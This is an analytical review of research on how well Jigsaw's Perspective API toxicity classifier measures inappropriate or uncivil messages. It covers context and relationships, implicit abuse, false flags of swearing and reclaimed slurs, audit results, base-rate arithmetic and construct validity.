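The annotators noticed that whether a message was appropriate often depended on whether it was teasing. "You are so dumb" is probably a joke between siblings or best friends, but it is an insult in many other relationships. Swearing can also be a sign of solidarity between close friends or co-workers. Most of these examples fit the idea that people are more lenient in close relationships, so separate thresholds for different relationships could handle them.

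Other teasing does not fit the formula. Jurgens and colleagues list "Sorry, were we 2-0 against you? I forget." as appropriate from a rival or competitor and inappropriate from a teammate or fellow club member. The formula predicts the opposite, because teammates would normally count as closer than rivals and neither has obvious power over the other. It misses that rivals expect to taunt each other, while teammates expect support. Whether the listener expects support also affects "At least you called him by his correct name", which can be encouragement from a spouse but a subtle insult from somebody less supportive.

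Taboo topics are the strongest evidence against a common order that ranks messages from most to least acceptable in every relationship. Jurgens and colleagues cite earlier research showing that siblings may discuss their past romantic relationships in detail, while the subject is often taboo between romantic partners. Yet partners can say intimate things to each other that would be wrong between siblings. Neither relationship is simply stricter than the other, so a single score can't account for both taboos, even with a separate threshold for each relationship.

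The conflict between parents and bosses probably has a similar explanation. A woman's looks are an ordinary topic in many families but a risky one for a manager. Asking how someone knows something can be part of a manager's job, but from a parent it may sound like a dismissal of the child's opinion. In the formula, "She is actually so attractive" therefore ranks higher than "How would you know?" at work and lower at home.

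Brown and Levinson's formula can accommodate this, since it allows the rank of an act, R, to vary with the situation. But the repair fails if R depends on the relationship as well as the message, because the left side of the inequality is then no longer a context-blind score.

Berezin and colleagues argue more generally that most detection models wrongly treat toxicity as a property of the text. They propose measuring it by the share of replies that are negative. The same words can then score differently when they come from a boss than when they come from a friend, so the error bound does not apply to this measure. However, it can be computed only after people reply, and an employee may not reply honestly, or at all, to a private message from a boss.

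### How often the relationship matters

The size of the problem depends on how many ordinary messages change from acceptable to inappropriate when the relationship changes. Jurgens and colleagues estimated this from PRIDE, a collection of 64,844 turns of film dialogue that records the relationship between the speakers. They removed very short and very long turns and those that mentioned particular people, companies, countries or nationalities, which left 47,801.

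The team then used their best model, a language model trained on the annotators' judgements, to classify each line as appropriate or inappropriate in its actual relationship and in others from the collection. Of the lines it classified as appropriate in their actual relationship, it classified about 19% as inappropriate in at least one other. The team left out enemies, which they considered an unusual case.

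On the dataset's test items, the judge had a precision of 0.666, a recall of 0.736 and an F1 of 0.698, and it flagged too many messages as inappropriate. At the base rate of 43.6% reconstructed earlier, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of acceptable items. For messages between friends, only 12% of its flags were correct.

The wording suggests that the 19% counts lines flagged as inappropriate in at least one other relationship. If so, false positives could inflate it considerably. PRIDE has 18 relationships, so without enemies each line has 16 alternatives, and a false positive in any of them is enough to count the line. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1.3% would produce the 19% even if no line really depended on the relationship. The errors are surely not independent, and the model also misses some inappropriate pairings, but the estimate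 could easily be too high.

Implausible pairings of lines and relationships may raise the estimate further, because the annotators skipped them, while the model labeled film lines even in relationships where they might make no sense. On the other hand, the estimate covers fewer relationships than the 49 in the dataset, and a line acceptable in all of PRIDE's relationships might be inappropriate in one of the others. Film dialogue also differs from everyday speech, but it is hard to know which way that biases the result.

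Even if 19% is right, a context-blind classifier's error rate could be much lower. Such a classifier must misjudge a line in at least 1/17 of cases, or about 6%, if the line fails in only one of 17 relationships, and in at least 8/17, or 47%, if the line is almost evenly split. If the other 81% of lines are acceptable everywhere, the minimum error over all lines and relationships is between about 1% and 9%. A good context-blind classifier would therefore handle most film dialogue easily, and its errors would be concentrated in a minority of lines.

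### What a context-blind score can still do

A context-blind classifier can still flag messages that are inappropriate almost everywhere, such as serious threats, and allow those that are acceptable almost everywhere. Jurgens and colleagues list "Oh I see, I'm sorry I misunderstood" as appropriate in ten relationships, from boss to complete stranger, and inappropriate in none. The bound is zero for this message, so missing context cannot explain a classifier's error on it.

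The ideal score for setting a threshold is p(x), the share of relationships in which message x is inappropriate. Flagging every message with p(x) above one half gives the fewest errors. If all relationships are equally common, a site that flags only messages that are inappropriate in at least 90% of them will have a precision of at least 90%. Its recall will depend on how much of the offence comes from those messages.

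A score of this kind can also rank a mixed collection of messages well, although it can't rank different uses of the same message. Suppose one message is inappropriate in nine of ten relationships and another in one of ten. Ranking all 20 uses by p(x) gives an AUC of 0.90, and flagging only the first message gives an error rate of 10%.

The bound alone therefore doesn't explain why Perspective API did about as well as chance. A better context-blind score could have beaten chance on any test set in which some messages are inappropriate in more relationships than others. The dataset leaves less room for this than ordinary conversation would, because its selection favoured messages with mixed judgements. Perspective API also estimates toxicity, not p(x), and can give a score close to zero to a polite compliment that would be inappropriate from any boss, teacher or police officer.

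## Which messages does it miss, and which does it flag wrongly?

Perspective API mostly misses messages that do harm in ordinary or polite words, such as gossip, sarcasm and belittling compliments. It wrongly flags many harmless messages that contain swearing or slurs. Much of the evidence comes from versions of the tool that Jigsaw has since retrained, but researchers who tested it in 2024 still found both kinds of error.

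### Rudeness and gossip in office email

The most detailed evidence on misses comes from workplace email. *Say 'YES' to Positivity* (Bhat, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) introduces ToxiScope, a dataset built from the Avocado collection of 938,035 emails from 279 employees of an information technology company. It divides toxic sentences into three classes, based on research into impoliteness.

| Class | What it covers | Example | Sentences |
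|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | Sarcasm, stereotypes, curt orders, rudeness | "I want you to give me the numbers by 9PM today." | 859 |
| Gossip | Mocking or complaining about somebody absent | "How does this guy function in society?" | 246 |
| Offensive | Profanity, bullying, harassment, discrimination, violence | "Your backside is banging in that dress." | 105 |

Only the offensive class, less than 9% of the total, resembles the explicit toxicity that Jigsaw built its tool to catch. Relationships also matter. A manager might send the curt order in the table without offending anyone, but a new colleague probably could not.

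Three crowd workers judged each sentence after reading the whole email and the previous email in the thread. Bhat and colleagues labelled a sentence toxic if at least one worker did. The dataset has 10,110 sentences, of which 1,210 are toxic according to the paper's tables, or 1,120 according to its text.

Toxic sentences are rare in office email. In a random batch of about 800 sentences, annotators marked only about two (0.29%) as toxic. The team therefore tried using Perspective API to find likely candidates, but it flagged only about 0.1% of the collection. If both percentages are right, it could have found at most about a third of the toxic sentences, even if every flag was correct. One sentence of gossip that the annotators marked as toxic scored 0.15 on Perspective API.

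Bhat and colleagues found their candidates with other classifiers and then tested Perspective API on 1,935 of the labelled sentences. Its recall and false positive rate imply these counts, which also reproduce the average F1 that they report:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 45 | 162 | 207 |
| Not toxic | 16 | 1,712 | 1,728 |
| Total | 61 | 1,874 | 1,935 |

The tool missed 78% of the toxic sentences, but it did far better than chance, since about 74% of the sentences it flagged were toxic, compared with only 11% of the whole test set. Its recall was 21 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, whereas the two rates were roughly equal on the messages of Jurgens and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Bhat and colleagues did not select sentences for being acceptable in some relationships and wrong in others, so many of their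 sentences would be rude from anybody.

The test set contains only 21 offensive sentences, so at least 24 of the 45 correct flags were for impoliteness or gossip. Recall on those two classes therefore lies between 13% and 24%. The tool probably caught mainly the rude sentences that contain rude words.

The one-vote rule makes the tool look worse than a majority rule might. Jigsaw labels each training comment with the share of raters who called it toxic, so a sentence that offends one rater in three would have a label of about 0.33 and should not be flagged at a threshold of 0.7. Some of the 162 misses are probably sentences that most readers would accept. A company may still want to know about a remark that upsets one employee in three, but Perspective API is not designed to find it.

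### Why the training comments don't help

Bhat and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on several existing abuse datasets and tested each version on the office emails. They do not report a false positive rate for every version, but their recall and accuracy figures imply the rates below.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Wikipedia comments | 17% | 1.4% |
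| Perspective API | 22% | 0.9% |
| BERT trained on microaggressions | 37% | 4.9% |
| BERT trained on ToxiScope | 43% | 1.7% |

Perspective API's misses seem more likely to come from its training data than from any peculiarity of Jigsaw's model. Jigsaw trained it partly on comments from Wikipedia, and it finds 85% of the toxic comments there. A different model trained on such comments misses about as much office rudeness as Perspective does. BERT trained on programmers' discussions on GitHub, where the abuse is mostly explicit, had a recall of only 5%.

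The microaggression data helped more. A microaggression is an everyday slight that conveys hostility or contempt towards somebody because of a group they belong to, often unintentionally. But a ready-made microaggression classifier did badly on the same test, with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 44%. That comparison is unfair to the classifier because the team had used it to find candidate sentences, and many of the dataset's acceptable sentences were its false alarms.

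Even BERT trained on ToxiScope missed more than half of the toxic sentences. Given only the sentence, it found 75% of the offensive ones, 33% of the gossip and 31% of the impolite ones. Human annotators also agreed less on gossip and impoliteness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 and 0.29, compared with 0.77 for offensive sentences. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as rude.

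### Insults that the reader has to infer

Politicians receive many insults that make sense only to readers who know something about the target. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) describes ParityBOT, a Twitter bot that used Perspective API to find abuse of women candidates and posted an encouraging tweet in response. It processed about 12.7 million tweets during elections in Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The team then searched the tweets for three well-known belittling names and counted how many of the matches scored above 0.9.

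| Name | Target | Tweets | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate Barbie" | Catherine McKenna, Canada's environment minister | 471 | 24 |
| "Cindy" | Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister | 685 | 24 |
| "Commala" | Kamala Harris, US vice-presidential candidate | 589 | 14 |

Perspective API scored the phrase "Climate Barbie" at 0.06. None of its words is abusive, but it insults a minister by comparing her to a doll. Recognizing "Cindy" as an insult takes even more knowledge, because it is an ordinary first name. A reader has to know that the prime minister is called Jacinda, that she dislikes the nickname and that critics use it to make her sound like a girl.

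The tool flagged under 4% of these tweets, but this only roughly measures how many it missed. Comer and colleagues counted every tweet that contained one of the names, including any that criticised the name or quoted someone else using it. They call the unflagged tweets "potentially hateful". The threshold of 0.9 is also strict, and some unflagged tweets may have scored just below it.

In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, Strathern and Pfeffer (2022) studied the 5,000 most retweeted messages to the actress Amber Heard, who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Two annotators sorted the messages into explicit misogyny, such as insults and calls for violence; implicit misogyny, such as sarcasm and insinuation; and everything else. The average toxicity scores were 0.572 for explicit misogyny, 0.493 for implicit misogyny and 0.193 for the rest.

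On average, the tool did react to implicit misogyny, and a low threshold would catch a good part of it. But scores for implicit tweets ranged almost evenly from low to high, with more at the very low end than at the very high end. Sarcastic and cynical tweets had the lowest average of any class, at 0.356. One tweet that calmly thanked Heard for proving that people would never take male victims seriously scored 0.28. Strathern and Pfeffer point out that all its words are positive.

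The definition of implicit misogyny is broad enough to include tweets that side with Depp or doubt Heard's account, which some readers would consider opinions about a court case. If those readers are right, a low toxicity score for such a tweet may be correct. The sarcastic thanks is a clearer miss because the writer is plainly mocking Heard.

Sexual remarks can be just as polite on the surface. For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short examples to test the model that Jigsaw released in 2022. An example containing "You look too beautiful to do this job" scored 23.5%. Another, which complimented the listener's dress and then suggested she would look better without it, scored 22.9%, while the three researchers rated it 85% on average. They presumably imagined a stranger or an acquaintance saying it, since the remark might well be welcome from a spouse.

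The overall recall in this test was only 5%, but that is weak evidence of how many everyday messages the tool misses. For each category, the researchers wrote 15 examples, checking that each scored below 0.5, and then wrote 10 more using what they had learned. The individual scores show that the tool can miss obvious sexual harassment, but the low recall mainly shows that people can fool it if they try.

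### Swearing that nobody minds

False flags often have a simpler cause. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each participant rated 20 random comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and each comment was rated by five people. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher.

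The researchers deliberately included many comments with middling and high Perspective scores, so the tool's overall accuracy on this set means little, and results within a narrow range of scores are more useful. Participants judged only 37% of the comments scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 to be toxic, and about half of those scoring above 0.9. The standard for toxicity was fairly demanding, since a comment that most raters called "slightly toxic" counted as a false flag.

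The team examined the 200 comments with the largest gaps between the tool's score and the participants' average rating. In half of them the tool's score was too high, and 82% of those contained profanity that participants did not find toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although all five raters called it not at all toxic. Other comments used a negative word for emphasis or affection, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing". Because the team looked only at the largest disagreements, swearing may not account for 82% of all false flags.

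The other 100 comments scored too low. Attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them, and political messages that participants found toxic made up another 17%.

Smaller tests give similar results for swearing. Piedras and colleagues wrote 18 harmless sentences that used swear words to express, for example, surprise or congratulation, and Perspective API scored all of them as toxic. Comer and colleagues reviewed 355 of the New Zealand tweets that scored above 0.9 and judged 171 (48%) not toxic.

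That last figure probably overestimates false flags by Jigsaw's own definition. Two of the three reviewers passed "Are you seriously that stupid??????", which most people would call disrespectful. People who read a lot of political Twitter may have a high tolerance for insults. The reviewers' agreement was also weak, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whose judgement makes a flag wrong?

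In Kumar and colleagues' data, the five raters gave identical ratings to only 15% of comments. People who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a random comment toxic, other things being equal, and people who had been targets of abuse had 1.48 times the odds. People with more experience of being attacked can therefore agree with a flag that most raters consider wrong.

The researchers suggest giving each reader a personal threshold. They report that this raised accuracy at predicting which comments a person would not want to see from 37% to 68%, an improvement of 86%. Most of the gain comes from a poor starting point. The common threshold was the one with the best F1, which, as with random flagging, meant flagging nearly everything. Because it flagged so much, its precision of 35% implies that about a third of all the comments were unwanted, so a rule that never flagged anything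 would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Personal thresholds barely beat that rule, even though the researchers chose and tested each one on the same comments.

A personal threshold has the same limit as a separate threshold for each relationship, because neither changes the order of the scores. It can't suit somebody who enjoys swearing but hates politely worded sexist jokes.

### How an insult can be friendly

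When friends swear, the rude words that raise the toxicity score are often what make the exchange friendly. The same words from a stranger would cause offence, so by using them the speaker shows that they trust the listener to know no insult is meant. The listener confirms it by laughing or answering in kind. A politer phrase would not express the same trust, since anyone could say it to anyone.

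Whether swearing is friendly depends on both people understanding the relationship in the same way. If a manager swears at an employee, meaning to be friendly, the employee may laugh only because objecting is risky. The transcript could look the same if the employee were really amused, so neither a high score nor a low one would be right every time.

Linguists call the friendly use of rude forms mock impoliteness. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research showing that LGBTQ people use it with each other to cope with hostility. Drag queens may trade insults as a way to practise for, and laugh at, the insults they get from outsiders. Dias Oliva and colleagues warn that automated tools which ignore this social function may defeat their own purpose by silencing a group that moderation should protect. Leiden University's *Why a drag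 queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) also describes how software that removes insults and strong language can accidentally affect LGBTQ+ users.

Some of these words are reclaimed slurs, which the people they once targeted now use with pride or affection. Two gay friends may use a word with each other that would be an attack from a hostile stranger. If the rest of the message is the same, a context-blind classifier must misjudge one of the two uses.

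In their 2026 review of research on Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues cite the drag queen study and one other as evidence that the tool disproportionately flags reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ+ content. They report the same problem with African-American English. Newer software has not necessarily solved this problem. Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar found that large language models routinely label non-binary and queer speech as harmful, especially when it contains reclaimed slurs, according to USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024).

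### People who describe the abuse they received

A person who writes about an insult often has to repeat it. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 2,000 posts that commit a racial microaggression, which it calls acts, with 1,264 posts in which Black users recall receiving one. "You're too pretty for a Black girl" is an act, and a woman who tells her friends about the remark may quote it in full.

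Racist posts and posts that recount racism share many themes, such as appearance and criminality, and both often use first-person pronouns. Gunturi and colleagues argue that moderation software therefore tends to leave up racist posts that contain no abusive terms and remove the posts that recount them. They cite reports that Facebook and Nextdoor have removed Black users' posts about their experiences of racism. These reports cover whole moderation systems, including human moderators, so they do not show how often Perspective API wrongly flags such posts.

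The team's best model, a text-only classifier, separated acts from recalls with 95.4% accuracy, presumably because people who recall an insult also say where it happened or how they felt. But the model only had to choose between those two categories, and finding either among millions of ordinary posts would be much harder.

### The same errors in 2024

Jigsaw replaced its main model in 2022, so older results might no longer apply. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) provides the best check on a later version. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective API and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

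| Dataset | Type of hate | Share missed | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, in long comments | 21% | 3% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Explicit, in short posts | 21% | 42% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 55% | 22% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 75% | 1% | 0.83 |

The figures in the table are for Perspective API. It did best on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw helped train the tool on comments from that platform, and the auditors kept only comments that all annotators had agreed on. It missed more than half of the hateful messages in each of the two implicit hate sets. A typical ToxiGen sentence claims in calm, almost scientific language that people with darker skin are worth less.

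The tool ranked the ToxiGen sentences fairly well (AUC 0.83), even though most hateful ones scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them but also flagged more harmless sentences. On SBIC, the tool missed a smaller share of the hateful texts, but it ranked texts less well and wrongly flagged far more harmless ones. Amazon's service missed only 25% of the hateful texts in SBIC and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones, so the tool could have avoided much of its error on that set without any information about the speaker.

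Implicit hate of this kind differs from the messages that Jurgens and colleagues collected. A sentence that ranks people by skin colour is offensive coming from almost anyone, so a better classifier could identify such sentences from the text alone with almost no errors.

To find out why the services failed, two of the auditors read a sample of errors from HateXplain and ToxiGen. They also used a method called SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score by hiding words and recording how the score changes. Their main explanations for Perspective API were:

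- **Misses:** implicit hate (24%), descriptive statements (20%), positive words that lowered the score (8%) and indirect names for the target group (8%).
- **False flags:** slurs (23%), descriptive statements that mention a group (16%), replies that argue against hate (9%) and profanity (6%).

Words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" helped hateful sentences go undetected, while "queer", "black", "gay" and "loser" helped get harmless ones flagged. Perspective API had fewer problems than most of its rivals with neutral sentences that name a group. Jigsaw had worked on this problem after finding in its early tests that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

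The results for reclaimed slurs are less clear than the audit's summary suggests. The auditors concluded that the services in general over-flag reclaimed slurs, but they put none of Perspective API's sampled errors in that category. Some may be among the 23% they attributed to slurs. They also judged that 13% of the supposed false flags were hateful and 11% of the supposed misses were not, contradicting the datasets' labels.

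Profanity accounts for only 6% of the false flags in the audit, compared with 82% of the extreme cases that Kumar and colleagues examined. The datasets probably explain much of the difference. HateXplain and ToxiGen contain texts about social groups, where group names and slurs are common, whereas Kumar and colleagues sampled general social media and looked only at the largest disagreements. Swearing is likely to cause a larger share of false flags in messages between friends or siblings than it did in the audit.

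### Wording and what the speaker is doing

Small edits that barely change a text's meaning can change its score a lot. Kumar and colleagues found that "nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, while the same expression with spaces scored 0.93. Piedras and colleagues cite a test of an older version in which adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82, even though the message was still praise.

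People can also use the same words to do different things. A manager who tells a woman "You look too beautiful to do this job" is praising her looks, but he is also questioning whether she belongs at work. The harm comes from what he is doing to her, and she may have to keep working for him. The remark could be harmless between two actresses joking about a role as a coal miner, but the classifier would give it the same score.

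## What do the recall and precision gaps show about what the tool measures?

Perspective API's score seems to reflect how closely a text resembles open abuse. In some collections of messages, the texts that resemble open abuse overlap well with those people find inappropriate, but in the messages Jurgens and colleagues studied, they hardly overlap at all. Low recall alone can't establish what the score reflects, because low recall has four possible causes.

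| Possible cause of low recall | Check |
|---|---|
| The threshold is too high | Try every threshold |
| The tool measures a different construct from the labels | Compare the definitions |
| The input lacks information that the judgement needs | Judge the same text in different contexts |
| The labels are unreliable | Measure agreement between annotators |

A tool has construct validity if its results reflect the concept, or construct, that researchers want it to capture. Precision is a first clue to whether the results do.

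### What a flag adds to the base rate

Suppose a reader knows only the base rate b of a collection. The odds that a message drawn from it is inappropriate are b / (1 − b). If a classifier has flagged the message, the odds become

b / (1 − b) × recall / false positive rate.

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate. When it is 1, precision equals the base rate, and a flag gives no information about whether a message is inappropriate. Perspective API's ratio was close to 1 on the relationship messages. Its recall was also low on office email and on the calmly worded hate in ToxiGen, but its flags there were far more informative.

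| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship messages | 9.7% | 10.3% | 0.9 | 44% | 42% |
| Office email | 22% | 0.9% | 23 | 11% | 74% |
| ToxiGen | 25% | 1% | about 25 | 50% | about 96% |

In office email, the odds that a message was rude were about 1 to 8 overall, but almost 3 to 1 if the tool flagged it. A detector with low recall and high precision is still valid, because its flags are usually right even though it finds only part of its target. A company could act on the flags and look for the remaining rudeness by other means, but that would not work for the relationship messages.

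High precision can depend on which messages the tool is tested on, so the same detector could look valid in an office but useless in a group chat. If colleagues seldom swear at each other in fun, a swear word in an office email is good evidence of rudeness. But swearing between friends isn't good evidence of rudeness, and harmless swearing caused many of the tool's false flags on social media.

### Trying every threshold

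The threshold is the easiest cause to rule out. A researcher moves it from 0 to 1 in small steps and recalculates recall, precision and the false positive rate at each one. If some threshold gives high recall without too many false positives, the original threshold was the problem. This was at least partly true for ToxiGen, whose sentences the tool ranked fairly well by toxicity.

In *Incivility or invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Any threshold that caught half of the uncivil tweets would therefore have had a precision below 25%, meaning that more than three in four flags would have been wrong.

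The scores could carry some information about incivility even though the F1 was only 0.33 at the best threshold. A threshold low enough to flag every tweet gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate of incivility. That F1 can't exceed 0.33 either, so the base rate must have been about 20% or less. If it was 20%, the best threshold did no better than flagging everything. If it was 5%, flagging everything would have given an F1 of only 0.10, so the tool clearly beat chance but was still a poor measure of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues quote the F1 without the base rate, so either case is possible.

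This cause remains possible for the relationship messages because the published result covers only a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold would be useful only if it added inappropriate items faster than acceptable ones.

### Comparing definitions

Researchers can check whether the tool and the labels measure different constructs by comparing the definitions behind them. They should also look at the instructions that annotators followed, which may differ from the published definition. Rieder and Skop quote Jigsaw's instructions to its raters. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025, since revised) prints its instructions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, for scoring political incivility in politicians' tweets from 0 to 3.

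| Source of the definition | What makes a text count | Whose reaction matters |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's public definition | It is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave | People in the discussion |
| Jigsaw's instructions to raters | It is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone leave | People in the discussion |
| Jurgens and colleagues | It would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable, given the relationship | The listener |
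| *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* | It contains insults, contempt, profanity, derogatory labels or delegitimising attacks | Nobody's, since only the author's stance counts |

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, recommend asking who suffers the harm. They note that Perspective API focuses on readers who may leave a discussion, while many tests of language models ask whether a text harms the people it describes. The question is just as useful for everyday messages, because an employee who feels uncomfortable may not be in a discussion they can leave, and office gossip harms someone who never reads it.

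Recall can easily be as low as Jurgens and colleagues found if the tool measures toxicity rather than inappropriateness. Suppose one in ten inappropriate messages is also toxic in Jigsaw's sense, and the tool finds 80% of those. Its recall on inappropriate messages is then 8%, plus whatever it catches by accident, even though it detects toxicity well. But if toxic messages were just a small subset of inappropriate ones, precision would be high. The low precision suggests that in this dataset, rude wording is about as common in messages that listeners accept as in those they don't.

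Researchers sometimes rely on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity alone. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), which examines posts by US legislators, quotes the definition and calls it reasonable to assume that a toxicity classifier can identify the markers of political incivility. The study uses Detoxify, an open model trained on Jigsaw's public data, and counts 24,242 tweets (0.8%) as uncivil, with a cutoff of 0.82 based on hand annotation. Using hand annotation to choose a better cutoff doesn't help the classifier detect forms of incivility that its scores don't reflect, so the 0.8% may be closer to the share of openly abusive tweets.

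Toxicity scores are somewhat safer for tracking trends in incivility than for counting uncivil messages. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) applied what they call a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the study for using toxicity scores without discussing how toxicity differs from incivility. The trend may still be real, because a tool that misses the same share of incivility every year can show whether incivility is rising. But a rise in swearing alone would also raise the scores. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* offers some support for the trend, since it finds an increase using instructions written for incivility itself.

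Averaging scores over many passages doesn't necessarily remove the errors either. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) tested Perspective API on three news programmes. People perceived significant differences in incivility between the programmes, but the tool could not reliably tell them apart. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many passages, but the study traced part of the failure to a systematic error, in which the tool treated the mention of an identity as evidence of incivility. American political talk mentions identities constantly because it often sets one group against another.

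### Changing the context and measuring agreement

Researchers test whether the input lacks information by keeping the text fixed and changing the context, as Jurgens and colleagues did by varying the relationship between the people communicating. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the missing context is an earlier sentence. "They should all be killed" sounds violent on its own, but not after a remark about experiments that somebody launched with a bug.

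Another check is to give people exactly the input the classifier received. If they can judge it and the classifier can't, the input contains enough information and the problem is in the classifier. People could presumably judge most ToxiGen sentences this way, but for many of the relationship messages they could only guess.

Whether missing information matters also depends on what the tool is meant to measure. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* withheld the politician, party and country from GPT-4.1 and told it to ignore whether a claim was true and whether it agreed. Those choices make sense for measuring the author's stance, because they make it harder for the model to treat parties differently. For the relationship messages, however, the omitted facts often determine the answer.

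Unreliable labels can make even a perfect classifier look poor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are inappropriate, and that annotators mislabel 5% of those and 5% of the rest. They will label 140 messages inappropriate, 95 correctly and 45 by mistake. A perfect classifier flags the 100 messages that really are inappropriate, of which 95 are labeled that way. Its measured recall is 95/140, or 68%, and its precision is 95%. When the target is rare, label errors of this kind lower recall much more than precision. Such errors would have to be far more common to explain a precision near the base rate.

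Researchers usually check labels by measuring how much annotators agree. Agreement was low at first for the relationship messages, and low for gossip and impoliteness in office email. Missing information can cause low agreement, because annotators who imagine different situations will give different answers. The relationship annotators agreed far more after discussing what each message meant, but discussion can also raise agreement because people persuade each other. Giving annotators more context without letting them confer would better test whether missing information caused the disagreement.

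For the relationship messages, the evidence is strongest for two explanations of the gaps, that the tool measures something other than inappropriateness in context and that it lacks information needed to judge it. Label errors probably contribute less. For the congressional tweets, the F1 score rules out only the choice of threshold as an explanation.

### What 83 baseline studies measured

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective API was never fit to be the standard research measure of toxicity. They compare its development with the usual procedure in social science, in which researchers turn a broad concept into a precise definition, build an instrument to measure it, and justify both steps with evidence.

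They object that the construct assumes toxic comments make people leave. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Saveski and colleagues likewise found that toxic Twitter conversations tend to have larger reply trees. This evidence counts against the claim that toxic comments drive all readers away, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that the target of the abuse leaves while onlookers stay and reply.

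Hartmann and colleagues also object that Jigsaw's raters applied a different standard from the public definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, while the instructions let raters call a comment toxic for either reason alone. This mismatch makes the score harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain low recall, because a looser standard should lead to more flags. The instructions could even have covered a boss's polite but unwelcome compliment, because it would be likely to make the listener withdraw. But the raters saw no context, so they could not have known that a boss had written it.

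These problems affect how to read the 83 papers that mainly test the tool. Tests that use labels for something else, such as hate speech, show only how much that construct overlaps with toxicity as the tool measures it. Toxicity labels usually come from the same rating scheme as Perspective API's training data, so good agreement with them shows that the model has learned the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that neither kind of test establishes the validity of Jigsaw's construct.

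The argument fits the relationship test well but is less convincing as a claim about all tests that use toxicity labels. Vidgen and colleagues used their own annotators, and the tool still ranked the tweets well. This agreement with independent readers is some evidence of validity, but only a study of what readers do after seeing toxic comments could show that such comments drive people out of discussions.

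The figure of 83 depends on how one person sorted the papers. As a cross-check, the team used a language model, whose labels for the type of use matched that person's in 80% of cases. The team changed three labels after looking again. A few misplaced papers would not affect the argument about what such tests can show.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Because Jigsaw retrains the model, a published baseline result describes only the version the researchers queried. Rieder and Skop recorded numbered releases, the sixth in August 2018. When Hartmann and colleagues scored their archive in 2026, the service provided no public version identifier. Jigsaw had announced updates in an online group but warned that it could not cover every change there.

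When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Their rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. If somebody repeated the relationship test today and got a different recall, they could not tell whether the difference came from a change in Jigsaw's model or from their own procedure.

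The archive of 5.9 million scores solves part of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026, covering all six production attributes, and recorded the time of each query. They published identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to compare future classifiers with Perspective API as it was in mid-2026, but not to find out how an earlier model would have scored the same texts in 2019 or 2023.

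### The case for the tool

Critics know so much about Perspective API's faults partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its rivals. It published model descriptions, training data, research papers and its own tests for bias. Rieder and Skop say the tool is in many ways an exception among large internet companies' moderation systems, which outsiders can rarely examine. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse. They also complain that Jigsaw left out important details, such as who the annotators were.

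Perspective API also did comparatively well on ordinary social media posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a dataset representative of one day on Twitter. Perspective often outperformed the other models across languages, although academic classifiers had done better in earlier tests on standard academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's stronger results on Twitter to Jigsaw's emphasis on real-world performance and on text unlike the training data.
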